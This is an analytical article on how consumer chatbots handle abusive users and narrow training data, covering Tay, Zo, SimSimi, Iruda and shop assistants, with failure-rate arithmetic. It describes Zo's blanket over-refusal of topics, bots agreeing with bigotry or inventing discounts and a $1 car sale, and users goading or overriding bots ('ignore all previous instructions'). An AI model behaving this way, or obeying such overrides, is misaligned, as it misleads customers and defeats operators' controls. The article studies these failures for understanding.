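# How Consumer Chatbots Hold Up Against Abusive Users and Narrow Training Data

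## What a deployed chatbot consists of and how hostile use reaches it

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Scholars usually count ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, as the first. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) explains that ELIZA picked out keywords in what a person typed and applied hand-written rules to them. Shops, banks and public offices now use chatbots to answer customers, and other companies sell them as companions or entertainment.

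Developers test chatbots before release, mostly on sample questions or with paid testers. After release, users ask questions nobody anticipated, write in other languages, insult the chatbot, and sometimes deliberately try to make it say something embarrassing. A chatbot that passed its tests can still handle this badly. How badly, and in what way, depends largely on how it produces its replies.

### One message through three designs

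Suppose a customer of a furniture shop types, "The lamp came smashed. Do I get my money back or not, you useless bot?" The message contains a question the shop could answer and an insult it could ignore.

A retrieval chatbot composes nothing. It searches a training corpus (the body of text or conversations from which a chatbot learned or from which it picks its replies) and outputs the stored reply that fits best. In the simplest version the program turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, the vector $c$, and compares it with a vector $r$ for each reply in the corpus $C$. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) gives the rule:

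$$\text{response}(c, C) = \arg\max_{r \in C} \frac{c \cdot r}{|c|\,|r|}$$

The fraction measures how close the two vectors are to pointing in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Suppose the corpus contains "Sorry about that, send us a photo and we'll refund you", which scores 0.62, and "Useless yourself", left over from a chat log, which scores 0.66 (both scores are invented). The customer gets the second reply because it scores higher. More elaborate systems train a model to do the scoring, but according to Roller, Dinan and colleagues in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the candidates are typically still all the replies in the training set. Cleverbot, a chatbot open to the public, worked by retrieval, and *A Bi-Encoder LSTM Model For Learning Unstructured Dialogs* (2021) still classed most chatbots in production as retrieval-based.

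A model trained on conversations writes its own reply, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During training the developers supply a conversation $x$ and the reply $y$ that a person really gave, and adjust the model to increase

$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token of that reply given the conversation and the tokens before it. Roller and colleagues, who built the chatbot BlenderBot at Facebook, did this with 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on smaller and more specific data, in this case conversations between crowdworkers (people paid per task) that displayed empathy, personality or knowledge of a topic. Such a model would probably meet the smashed lamp with sympathy, because its crowdworkers met bad news that way. It might also answer the insult with another one, Reddit being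 Reddit. It has no access to the shop's refund rules, and if it promises a refund, that is only because similar words followed similar messages in its corpus.

A shop that wants a chatbot today would more likely take a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, and give it a narrow job without training it at all. The operator writes a system prompt, hidden instructions that tell the model what role to play, and connects a store of company documents. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) sets out the path of a message through one such system:

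1. The program converts the question into a vector and retrieves up to ten titles of relevant documents or sections.
2. The model receives the question and the titles, and classifies the question as inside or outside the chatbot's domain.
3. For a question inside it, the program fetches up to three documents, joins them to the system instructions and the question, and passes everything to the model, which generates the answer.
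4. For a question outside it, the model tells the user so and suggests rephrasing.

The lamp message would presumably retrieve titles like "Damaged on delivery" and pass the classification, and the chatbot would then politely state the shop's refund rule. No step removes the insult, so the model receives it along with the question.

A chatbot can have more than one barrier against requests it was not built to handle. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a help desk for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public database. A filter labels messages as on or off topic before any search, and the system prompt separately instructs the model to admit when the retrieved passages are insufficient.

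A chatbot can get an in-scope question wrong even when its document store contains the correct information. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 97 customer-service tasks for an invented bank, with a system prompt, 698 documents and another language model playing the customer. The prompt forbids making up policies and tells the model to let the customer know when it finds nothing. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the necessary documents directly, so that the models didn't have to search, the best result was 39.7%. The tasks were hard, needing nearly ten actions each on average, and the models dated from late 2025, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot would fail on simple questions about lamps.

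### What the training data leaves out

"Limited training data" can mean data that covers few topics, one kind of speaker, one language, or only polite users. A general language model learns from a very broad corpus, but any fine-tuning data and the conversations the operator used to test the bot are narrow. The company documents are also narrow, and although they are not training data, they leave similar gaps.

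| Gap | Bot with stored replies | Model trained on conversations | General model with a role and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few topics | Outputs the nearest reply, however poor the fit | Produces a fluent guess | Search finds nothing useful; the model may admit this or fill the gap from its general training |
| One kind of speaker | Replies suit that group's concerns and slang | That group's phrasing gets the best answers | Documents use the company's vocabulary, and customers use their own |
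| One language | Has no reply in any other | Handles other languages badly or not at all | Often copes with the language, but the documents and tests may exist in only one |
| Only polite users | Has no sensible reply to an insult | Has few examples of how a person deflects abuse | The operator does not know how the role holds up under hostility |

The 2020 survey *Natural Language Processing Advancements By Deep Learning* describes the topic gap as a problem of "out-of-corpus conversation": people can phrase plausible requests in so many ways that some will always match nothing in the data, and collecting larger corpora does not directly solve this.

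Chatbot fine-tuning data is more polite than real users are, partly by design. The crowdworkers whose conversations went into BlenderBot were explicitly told to avoid toxic or biased language, which made the model's output cleaner but left few examples of rude users in the fine-tuning data. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) warn in *SafetyKit* that crowdworker data probably differs a lot from what people type to a chatbot in actual use.

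### Robustness and the failure rate in use

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs differ from those in its training and tests, including inputs designed to make it fail. This is stricter than the usual standard in machine learning, which is that a model does well on new samples from the same datasets. *BREEDS* (2020) draws a similar contrast.

The difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use is a distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, distinguish two forms. In domain generalization the system meets groups that its training never included, such as Spanish speakers writing to an English-only bot. In subpopulation shift the groups are familiar but their proportions have changed, which is also how *Change is Hard* (2023) describes it. (Usage varies: *BREEDS* applies the same term to groups absent from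 training.)

Because Koh and colleagues write the data as a weighted mixture of groups, a formula for the failure rate in use follows at once. Let $w_g$ be the share of messages that come from group $g$ and $f_g$ the failure rate within that group. If every message belongs to exactly one group, the overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_g w_g f_g.$$

Here are some invented numbers for the furniture shop.

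| Group | Share of messages | Failure rate in group | Contribution to $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite customers, covered topics | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Polite customers, other topics or languages | 15% | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Abusive users | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| All messages | 100% | | 6.6% |

A test that leaves out the abusive users but keeps the other two groups in proportion gives a failure rate of (1.6 + 3.0) / 0.95, or about 4.8%. The shop then expects 484 failures in 10,000 messages but gets 660. The error equals the omitted group's share times the difference between its failure rate and everyone else's, here 0.05 × (40% − 4.8%), or roughly 1.8 points. A small group therefore significantly distorts the result only if it fails much more often than the rest. Leaving out an unusually easy group would make the bot look worse than it is. A test with only polite customers on covered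 topics would give a failure rate of 2%.

The shares also change. If a news story draws people who want to bait the bot, and the abusive share rises from 5% to 30%, $F$ rises to about 15.4% with no change to the software.

Roller and colleagues measured something close to $f_g$ for two kinds of conversation. They gave a small version of their fine-tuned model the openings of existing conversations and ran its replies through a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe. The classifier flagged 1.6% of replies when the openings came from polite crowdworkers and 9.5% when they came from Reddit. The classifier makes mistakes, but those alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference between replies from the same model.

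A chatbot's failure rate is harder to measure against deliberate attackers. Dinan and colleagues sent five chatbots 180 inputs in each of four settings: safe, noisy social-media text, unsafe, and adversarial. Unsafe replies often became more common as the inputs worsened, but some bots appeared safer against adversarial inputs than against plainly unsafe ones. The attackers used subtler language, and the researchers suspect that either the bots or the classifiers scoring the replies missed its meaning. If the classifiers missed it, the measured failure rate is too low.

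A total like 6.6% counts a clumsy answer about delivery times the same as a racist one, and it hides weak groups. In one WILDS example, a model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues therefore generally judge subpopulation shift by the worst group. A shop probably wants both the average and the worst-group figure, since its staff have to deal with the average and its reputation may depend on the worst group.

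### Four kinds of hostile use

"Abusive user" covers anyone who insults or harasses a chatbot or deliberately tries to make it misbehave, and these people want rather different things.

The lamp customer insulted the bot and wanted a refund. A plain insult like this may cause the bot to reply badly, by returning the insult, accepting it meekly, or losing track of the question, but it doesn't affect other customers.

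Someone who goads a bot wants the bad reply itself and works towards it over a conversation. Generative models tend to copy their current context, and every hostile message becomes part of the input for the next reply. Roller and colleagues therefore thought that filtering the training data would not be enough, because a user could still supply the unsafe material. A retrieval bot has a cruder version of this weakness, since a patient user can hunt for the wording that brings up a nasty stored reply. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites Microsoft's Tay and the Korean chatbot Iruda as vulnerable to such provocation. Goading normally affects only one conversation, but other people see the result when the bot posts in public or the user publishes a screenshot.

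Taking a bot off its task is mostly a problem for general language models, because other bots can do little else. A customer might get the furniture bot to write an essay, or tell it that the shop's rules no longer apply and it must approve a refund. Model developers counter this by ranking instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts its own fixed rules first, followed by system-level rules that OpenAI can vary, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally its default guidelines. Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default. A customer's "ignore all previous instructions" should therefore not override a developer's instruction to discuss only furniture. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likewise gives operators more trust than users in most matters, and treats documents and search results as information rather than instructions.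 It also notes that operators often do not monitor conversations live, so no employee is there to step in. Training aims to make models follow these rankings, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

Getting a shop's chatbot to write an essay costs the shop money but harms no other customer. Misuse can harm other customers when a bot can act on their records. In Shi and colleagues' fictional bank, the bot can look up balances and cancel cards, but the customer must first confirm two of four personal details. A user who got the bot to skip that check could access someone else's account.

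In all three designs, a user can corrupt what the bot says to other people only if the operator adds users' messages to the stored replies, retrains the model on its logs, or uses customers' ratings as a training signal. One person's message can then shape what the bot outputs to everyone afterwards. Roller and colleagues found that people make unsafe remarks in ordinary conversation data and expected models to imitate those remarks if they stay in the training corpus. Insults and goading that hurt no bystander at the time can therefore do so later if the operator trains on the logs without screening them.

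### Three types of harmful reply

Dinan and colleagues sort the harmful replies themselves into three types, which cut across the four kinds of hostile use.

The term "instigator effect" refers to a chatbot producing harmful content itself. The main example given is a hateful sentence about feminists from Tay. In a milder example, the research chatbot Alana read out a news item declaring Santa Claus dead, which does harm only if a child is listening.

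The yea-sayer effect occurs when a bot agrees with harmful content or otherwise responds to it badly. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women:(". A list of banned words will miss most such cases, because a reply like "I agree with you!" is harmful only in response to certain messages.

The impostor effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice as if it were qualified to do so. A participant in a study told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death. Siri had not actually given advice, so the case better fits the wider definition that Dinan and colleagues adopted in *SafetyKit*, which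 is a false impression of the system's nature or capabilities.

Cleaner training data helps mainly with the instigator effect. Dinan and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser, in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive language but still responded inappropriately to abuse. To avoid agreeing with a bigot or misleading a patient, a system has to detect what kind of situation it is in. The user need not be hostile, as the entirely cooperative Siri user shows. The categories also come from research on open-ended chat and fit sh ​ops imperfectly. A courteous, inoffensive reply that promises the lamp customer a refund the shop does not offer fits none of the three as first defined.

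## Chatbots that failed in public, from Tay to shop assistants

People usually cite Tay as proof that users can corrupt a chatbot. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. Microsoft had designed Tay to write like a 19-year-old American and to pick up habits of speech from the people who wrote to it. In those 16 hours it posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist, sexist or anti-Semitic. It is still unclear how much of the offensive content Tay had learned from users.

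### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Microsoft had some reason to expect Tay to do better. Its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, apparently the model for Tay, had held more than 40 million conversations with no major incident reported. Tay also gave safe, canned answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

Two days after launching Tay, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by its research head, Peter Lee. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes the main passages. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it, but he did not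 explain what the vulnerability was. A spokesperson had been no more specific the day before, telling the magazine eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

Many of Tay's worst tweets were sentences that users had asked it to repeat. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the developers built in this ability or it emerged from training.

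Repetition doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased the bot by doubting that it could summarise an encyclopaedia entry, and it replied with a tweet accusing the singer Taylor Swift of rape. The reporter had mentioned Swift's music earlier but had done little to provoke the accusation.

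At least four explanations are possible for a given tweet, and they have different consequences for anyone who runs a chatbot.

| Explanation | Where the words came from | Does it need a hostile user? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition on request | The user's own message | Yes, in the same conversation | Clear for many tweets |
| Imitation within a conversation | The bot's model, steered by the messages so far | Yes, in the same conversation | Plausible for replies to baiting |
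| Lasting learning | Messages from earlier users | Yes, but anyone can then get the reply | Microsoft meant Tay to learn from users, but outsiders can't tell how quickly it did |
| Original training corpus | Text that Microsoft collected before launch | No | Hard to rule out for unprovoked replies |

The reply about the Holocaust fits any of the last three explanations. So does the reply about Swift, though imitation within the conversation is a weaker explanation there because the reporter had written nothing similar. To separate the explanations, someone would have to put the same questions to Tay as it was at launch and as it was 16 hours later. Two saved versions of the bot and its logs would show whether its answers changed, even if nobody could explain the change in detail. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* is pessimistic about how much any post-mortem can explain because machine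 learning is hard to interpret, but that is probably too pessimistic in this case.

The tweets are also imperfect evidence of what the software did, because people may have written some of them. Readers noticed that Tay sent nearly identical messages in favour of gender equality to different people, and journalists suspected that Microsoft's staff had started editing its output.

Later accounts often assume that Tay learned from its conversations. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) attributes the shutdown to Tay's design and to what it produced "after learning from conversations". Miller and colleagues base an ethical argument on the same assumption. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that its developers, who cannot know how it will behave after release,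 should expect trouble and carry a greater burden of care than developers of ordinary software.

The argument is reasonable, but Tay supports only part of it. Tay could cause a scandal without learning anything because it would repeat any sentence on request, and a tester could have found that problem in an afternoon. The ordinary duty to test a product before release is enough to cover the tweets produced this way. The additional burden matters for tweets that came from lasting learning, and nobody has established which tweets those were.

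Miller and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the cause. They say Microsoft should have had people monitoring Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the offensive tweets and the attackers never knew whether they had succeeded. They find it unclear how closely Microsoft was watching, or whether it reacted to the tweets or to the outcry over them. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute on average, so if each took five seconds to check, nine people working at once could have checked them all before they went out. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, but a small company could hardly afford it for a year.

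On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online for a short time during testing. It tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. These tweets went to more than 200,000 followers. The loop, at least, looks like an ordinary software fault.

### Bots that users teach and bots that avoid the subject

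SimSimi, a Korean chatbot from 2002, is a much clearer case of users teaching a bot what to say. Users can teach it replies that, by design, it can then send to other people. Thailand banned the app in 2012 after users had taught it profanity and criticism of leading politicians. In Brazil, where it was popular with children, the service stopped in April 2018 amid accusations that it had sent sexual language, bullying and death threats. The developer called the suspension inevitable and admitted that the app had recently had a significant negative social impact in the country.

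Anyone would consider death threats to children a failure, while criticism of politicians is a failure mainly from a government's point of view. In both countries, the teaching feature worked as its developers had built it to, but they had left out a reliable way of deciding which lessons to accept.

Filtering is the obvious solution to try, but it is difficult to do well. Song, Hong and colleagues analysed 6,254,261 pairs of messages from SimSimi's logs in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*. They note that users defeat many automatic filters by deliberately misspelling words. A filter that compares words with a list misses any misspelling its developers did not anticipate.

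Microsoft released Zo as Tay's successor in December 2016 and tried to make it avoid whole subjects. Zo is the bot that told researchers it agreed that women exaggerate their problems at work. In July 2017, in a conversation about healthcare, it told a reporter that the Quran was very violent. A year later the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin criticised Zo for refusing to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, whether positive, negative or neutral, even though it would talk about Christianity.

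Over-refusal means refusing or deflecting a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one. It affects some users more than others. Someone who told Zo that their family came from the Middle East would presumably have met the same refusal as someone who wanted to insult people from there, while users with no connection to the region would never have noticed. Blocking topics also can't solve every problem, because a chatbot for the general public could hardly refuse to discuss women.

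Microsoft withdrew Zo from one platform after another during 2019. Zo's critics documented both kinds of error, but they tested it with questions they chose themselves, so we can't tell from their reports how often ordinary users ran into either.

### Iruda and its hundred million stored replies

More is known about Iruda, a South Korean chatbot also called Lee Luda, because a regulator investigated it and a court later ruled on it. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, developed it. Since 2016 the company had run Science of Love, an app to which people submitted their conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. For about $4.50, the app used details such as response times and emojis to estimate how much affection the other person felt for the user.

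Scatter Lab then used these conversations to build a chatbot, Iruda. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, which summarises the regulator's findings, the company trained its model on around 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected each reply.

Iruda was a retrieval chatbot. It was trained on the 9.4 billion messages to select a suitable reply, and it could output only replies from the 100 million. The corpus was enormous but narrow in one respect, because it consisted largely of private talk between couples and people who hoped to become couples. They were writing to one person who knew them well, so their messages could be sexual, cruel or identifying, and Iruda could repeat them to a stranger.

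The chatbot Iruda appeared on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 as a 20-year-old student who wanted to be everyone's friend. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* reports that it had more than 350,000 users within days, and the number passed 750,000 in less than a month. On 30 December a post about sexualising Iruda appeared on a forum with mostly male users. Others published guides to making it respond to sexual commands.

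Iruda then began sending hateful replies, several of which Buaeri lists in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. It called lesbians "disgusting", wrote that Black people looked creepy, and, when asked about disability, said that disabled people had to die. It also disclosed what looked like real names and home addresses. The company defended the service on 8 January 2021, then apologised and announced the suspension three days later.

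Scatter Lab had tested Iruda for about six months with some 2,000 people. *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021) cites a *JoongAng Ilbo* interview in which the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said it had picked biased and violent keywords from those conversations and banned the bot from using them. He conceded that this was not enough, since 820,000 people eventually talked to it.

A short calculation shows how much a pilot of this size can miss. Suppose one user in 10,000 tries a particular kind of provocation (the figure is invented) and that the testers behave like the public. The chance that at least one of $n$ users tries it is

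$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

For $n = 2{,}000$ this is about 18%, so the pilot would probably have missed the problem. Among 820,000 users, about 82 would try it, and a screenshot from one of them would be enough to cause a scandal. The pilot's real chance of finding the problem was probably lower than 18%, because few people who join a company's pilot are likely to want to embarrass it.

A larger pilot would have found more keywords, but a keyword list still misses replies that are offensive only in context. Kim gave the example "I don't like that person".

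### Whether Iruda's users taught it to hate

Scatter Lab maintained that Iruda had learned its offensive language from the original data, not from users after the launch. If so, the public put too much of the blame on the forum trolls and too little on the company.

The best evidence for the claim comes from the regulator, not Scatter Lab. A bot that selects stored messages can output a hateful sentence only if that sentence is already in its database. Users could influence which message it selected, but they couldn't write a new one unless the company was adding their messages to the database while the service ran.

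Iruda apparently was not learning from users' messages as they came in. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reports that on 8 January Kim rejected the comparison with Tay and wrote that Iruda's conversations with users would not be applied immediately to its learning system. He planned to use hostile messages as training material and to apply the first results in the first quarter of the year. The company suspended the bot three days later, which left very little time to do this.

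Two other observations fit the claim. First, if the names and addresses in Iruda's replies were real, they are much more likely to have come from old private messages than from strangers on Facebook, which would mean private material was reaching the public. Second, such messages do contain hate. Go, Nam and Song (2022) collected unethical expressions from Korean messenger conversations and found that swearing was the most common kind. Hateful and discriminatory expressions, especially those about nationality, race and gender, were more frequent than aggressive or sexual ones. They were often spread across a whole dialogue rather than contained in one word. These conversations were not Scatter Lab's data, but the findings make the explanation more believable.

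Other accounts contradict the claim that Iruda did not learn from its users. Go and colleagues themselves write that Tay and Iruda both learned from what users typed. The Korea Herald's subheading describes Iruda as "taught hate speech", and forum members thought that they were training it. The forum members may have misunderstood what they were doing. A user who leads a retrieval bot step by step to an obscene reply will feel that the bot has learned something. The earlier messages do affect which reply the bot selects in that conversation, but they don't carry over to the next user, who gets the obscene reply only if their own messages happen to match it.

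Much of what Scatter Lab says is open to doubt, however. In January it said that it had removed names and other identifying details from the data, but the regulator found that it had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. In the August interview Kim still insisted that the company had strictly removed personal information, and said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". Nobody can easily check the replies against their source now, because the company says it has erased the databases.

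The claim about the hateful sentences is very probably right, mainly because the design left few alternatives. Users still share some of the blame, because the sexual conversations took some effort on their part. But a plain question about lesbians was enough to bring up a hateful reply, so blocking hostile users would have reduced the sexual conversations and done little about the hateful replies.

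### The penalties and the relaunch

The authorities investigated Scatter Lab for possible violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, not for the offensive replies, according to the Korean news report *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*.

In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Among other things, the company had relied on a mention of "new service development" in its apps' terms. The commission judged that this did not let users anticipate that their messages would be used for a chatbot. The company had also published 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, containing 22 first names and 34 locations. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, adds that the company had processed information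 about people's sex lives without separate consent. Oh gives the total as 133 million won, which is probably an error.

The sum is about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users who had brought a class action and awarded each of them more than that. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that users had not given clear and meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary.

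Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person. Scatter Lab appealed. If all 600,000 users had sued and received the lowest amount, the company would owe 60 billion won, about 580 times what the regulator had demanded. Companies that want to train chatbots on real conversations therefore have legal and reputational reasons to be careful, although neither ruling made hateful output itself an offence.

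Scatter Lab brought Iruda back in October 2022. The most important change was a switch from retrieval to a generative language model, which the news report *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab* describes. Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* adds that the new design was meant to stop the bot from ever outputting a sentence a person had written. The company also pseudonymised personal information in the training data, introduced a model that detects abuse, and began penalising abusive users.

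While redeveloping the bot, the company asked Science of Love users for consent again and planned to have three people judge whether a piece of data was discriminatory. In August 2022 it published an ethics checklist it had written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups.

These changes address different problems. Generating replies makes a stranger's private message much less likely to appear word for word, though models can memorise parts of their training data. It does not by itself remove prejudice, because a model trained on hateful conversations can write hateful sentences of its own. Scatter Lab relied on the labelling and the abuse detection to deal with prejudice, but because it changed everything at once, even a clear improvement would not reveal which measure had worked.

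The company survived the scandal. By 2025 its new product Zeta, which lets users write stories with AI characters, was very popular among Korean teenagers. The news report *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* quotes the company as saying of Zeta, "We didn't build a chatbot like Lee Luda," and puts average use of its mobile app at 17.3 hours a month, compared with 2.3 for ChatGPT's.

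### Shop and delivery assistants

Assistants built on general language models rarely fail the way Iruda did, because they have no stock of private messages to repeat. More often, they do something the shop didn't want.

In December 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its ChatGPT-based assistant to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar. He published the exchange, but the dealer did not sell him the car. In January 2024 the chatbot of the parcel company DPD couldn't help a customer in Britain find a missing parcel. He then tested what else it would do, and it swore and wrote a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

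Customers have also asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, questions unrelated to shopping. In early 2026, a British shop's chatbot reportedly offered a customer a discount that the shop had never authorised.

These failures differ in how much harm they can do. Rufus answering an off-topic question is nearly harmless and may please the customer. The DPD poem embarrassed the company but misled nobody. An invented price or discount is more serious because a customer may rely on it. It is also harder for a safety classifier to catch, since "You can have it for a dollar" contains no offensive words and would be a correct answer if the item cost a dollar.

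The DPD customer also had a legitimate question and started playing with the bot only after it failed to answer, so he doesn't fit the picture of a troll who arrives with bad intentions. A better answer about the parcel might have prevented the incident more easily than a better filter. If the company's explanation is correct, the case is also a reason to repeat the tests after every update, because a bot that behaved acceptably before an update may not do so afterward.

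A shop can protect itself against discounts invented by its chatbot if its checkout accepts only codes from the shop's own list. The customer will still be disappointed, and may argue that the shop made an offer, but the shop doesn't automatically lose money. Letting the model set prices or issue refunds directly would remove this protection.

The Chevrolet and DPD incidents involved models that developers have since replaced. The British discount suggests that chatbots were still inventing promises in 2026, but a single report can't show whether they now do so less often.

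### Missing denominators and faked screenshots

No number of such stories adds up to a failure rate. Let $N$ be the number of conversations a bot has, $f$ the share in which it fails, and $q$ the chance that a failure becomes public. The expected number of public failures is then

$$R = N f q.$$

Newspaper readers see only the failures that become public. Suppose one bot has a million conversations, fails in 1% of them, and one failure in a thousand becomes public. Another has 100,000 conversations, fails in 0.1% of them, and one failure in ten becomes public. Both have ten public failures, although the first bot's failure rate is ten times as high.

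A bot that posts on Twitter, as Tay did, is far more likely to fail publicly than a shop's assistant, whose mistakes mostly come out through customers' screenshots. People publish what is funny or outrageous, so a chatbot that swears at a famous company's customer will get more attention than one that gives fifty people the wrong returns policy, though the wrong policy may well do more harm.

The same selection affects larger collections of cases. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, used 609 conversations with Iruda that users had posted as screenshots on a forum devoted to it. Annotators had sorted them by what the user seemed to be testing:

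| Apparent purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No test, just casual conversation | 300 |
| Technical test | 109 |
| Reaction to controversial social issues | 70 |
| Romance or "taming" the bot | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

Almost half had no testing purpose, even though someone had found each of them worth posting, so not everyone was trying to break Iruda. But the table covers only what members of one forum chose to show each other, and its percentages can't be generalized to other users. Someone the bot had insulted might not have wanted to join a fan forum to report it. The annotators also agreed only moderately about the purposes (a kappa of 0.604, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

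The absence of known failures is no better as evidence. Tay failed despite Xiaoice's record of 40 million conversations, and that record reflected only the problems that had become known. Xiaoice's users also wrote in another language, on other platforms and under other rules, so even an accurate failure rate for Xiaoice might have been little help in predicting how Tay would fare on Twitter.

In 2026, stories spread about misbehaving chatbots at McDonald's and Chipotle, but both were reportedly fake. A screenshot of a conversation is easy to edit, and a doctored one looks exactly like a real one. Because a company could also dismiss a real screenshot as fake, a claim of forgery, like Kim's about the Iruda screenshots, needs as much checking as the screenshot itself.

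A genuine conversation can also mislead people about its cause. Customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths noticed odd remarks from its assistant Olive, which could be mistaken for a language model's errors. Woolworths said that people had scripted them, so it would be wrong to count them as a failure of generative AI. The operator's logs could settle most such questions and show how many conversations went well, but companies seldom release them after an embarrassment.

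## How often people abuse chatbots, and why

Few companies publish their logs, but researchers and some operators have counted how often users insult chatbots, harass them or send them sexual messages. Their rates range from under 1% to about 30%, largely because they counted different things.

### Jabberwacky, Mitsuku and the Alexa Prize

Jabberwacky was an entertainment chatbot that went online in 1997 and chose its replies from what earlier users had typed. In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, De Angeli and Carpenter analysed its log for Monday, 22 November 2004. They selected 146 conversations, including every one with more than 20 user inputs, and dropped ten that were mostly not in English. In 14 of the remaining 136, the user mainly talked about hard-core sex.

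De Angeli and Carpenter's best-known figure is that 10% of the language was offensive. The magazine Times Higher Education and *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) both give it as 10% of the words users typed, but it is a share of the most common word stems. De Angeli and Carpenter took the stems that users had typed at least ten times, left out grammatical words, and found that about 10% of the remaining 147 were insulting or offensive. Those 147 stems occurred 3,829 times. If a tenth of those occurrences were offensive, they made up about 380 of the roughly 30,000 words that users typed (146 conversations, 41 inputs each, almost five words per input). The share of offensive words was therefore probably nearer 1% or 2%, allowing for rarer insults that the method ignored.

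The reported rate was much higher for Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot developed by Steve Worswick, with abuse, swearing or sexual talk in around 30% of users' inputs. Reports of this figure don't give the period it covers or explain how messages were counted, and it includes swearing that may not have been aimed at the bot. Other operators' numbers are even harder to use. The financial chatbot Cleo received about 2,000 requests for a date and over 1,000 for nude pictures in roughly a year, but no rate can be calculated without the number of conversations.

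The Alexa Prize gave researchers access to ordinary customers on a large scale. In this annual competition, Amazon let university teams build "socialbots" that people could talk to through its voice assistant. When a customer said "Alexa, let's chat", Amazon connected them at random to one of 15 bots, according to *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018). *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that customers started over a million conversations. They could rate each from one to five stars by how they felt about speaking with that bot again.

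Amazon also protected its customers, so the logs don't show how users would have treated completely unsupervised bots. According to *Conversational AI* (2018), the company restricted the topics, sent more traffic to better-rated bots in the early phase, and switched off any bot it caught giving profane or offensive replies until the team fixed the problem.

The team that built the socialbot Chirpy Cardinal checked every user message against a list of offensive phrases. Its paper, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), reports that conversations containing these phrases got lower ratings. Bad conversations could make people rude, or rude people could give lower ratings, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

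### Whom the abuse targets

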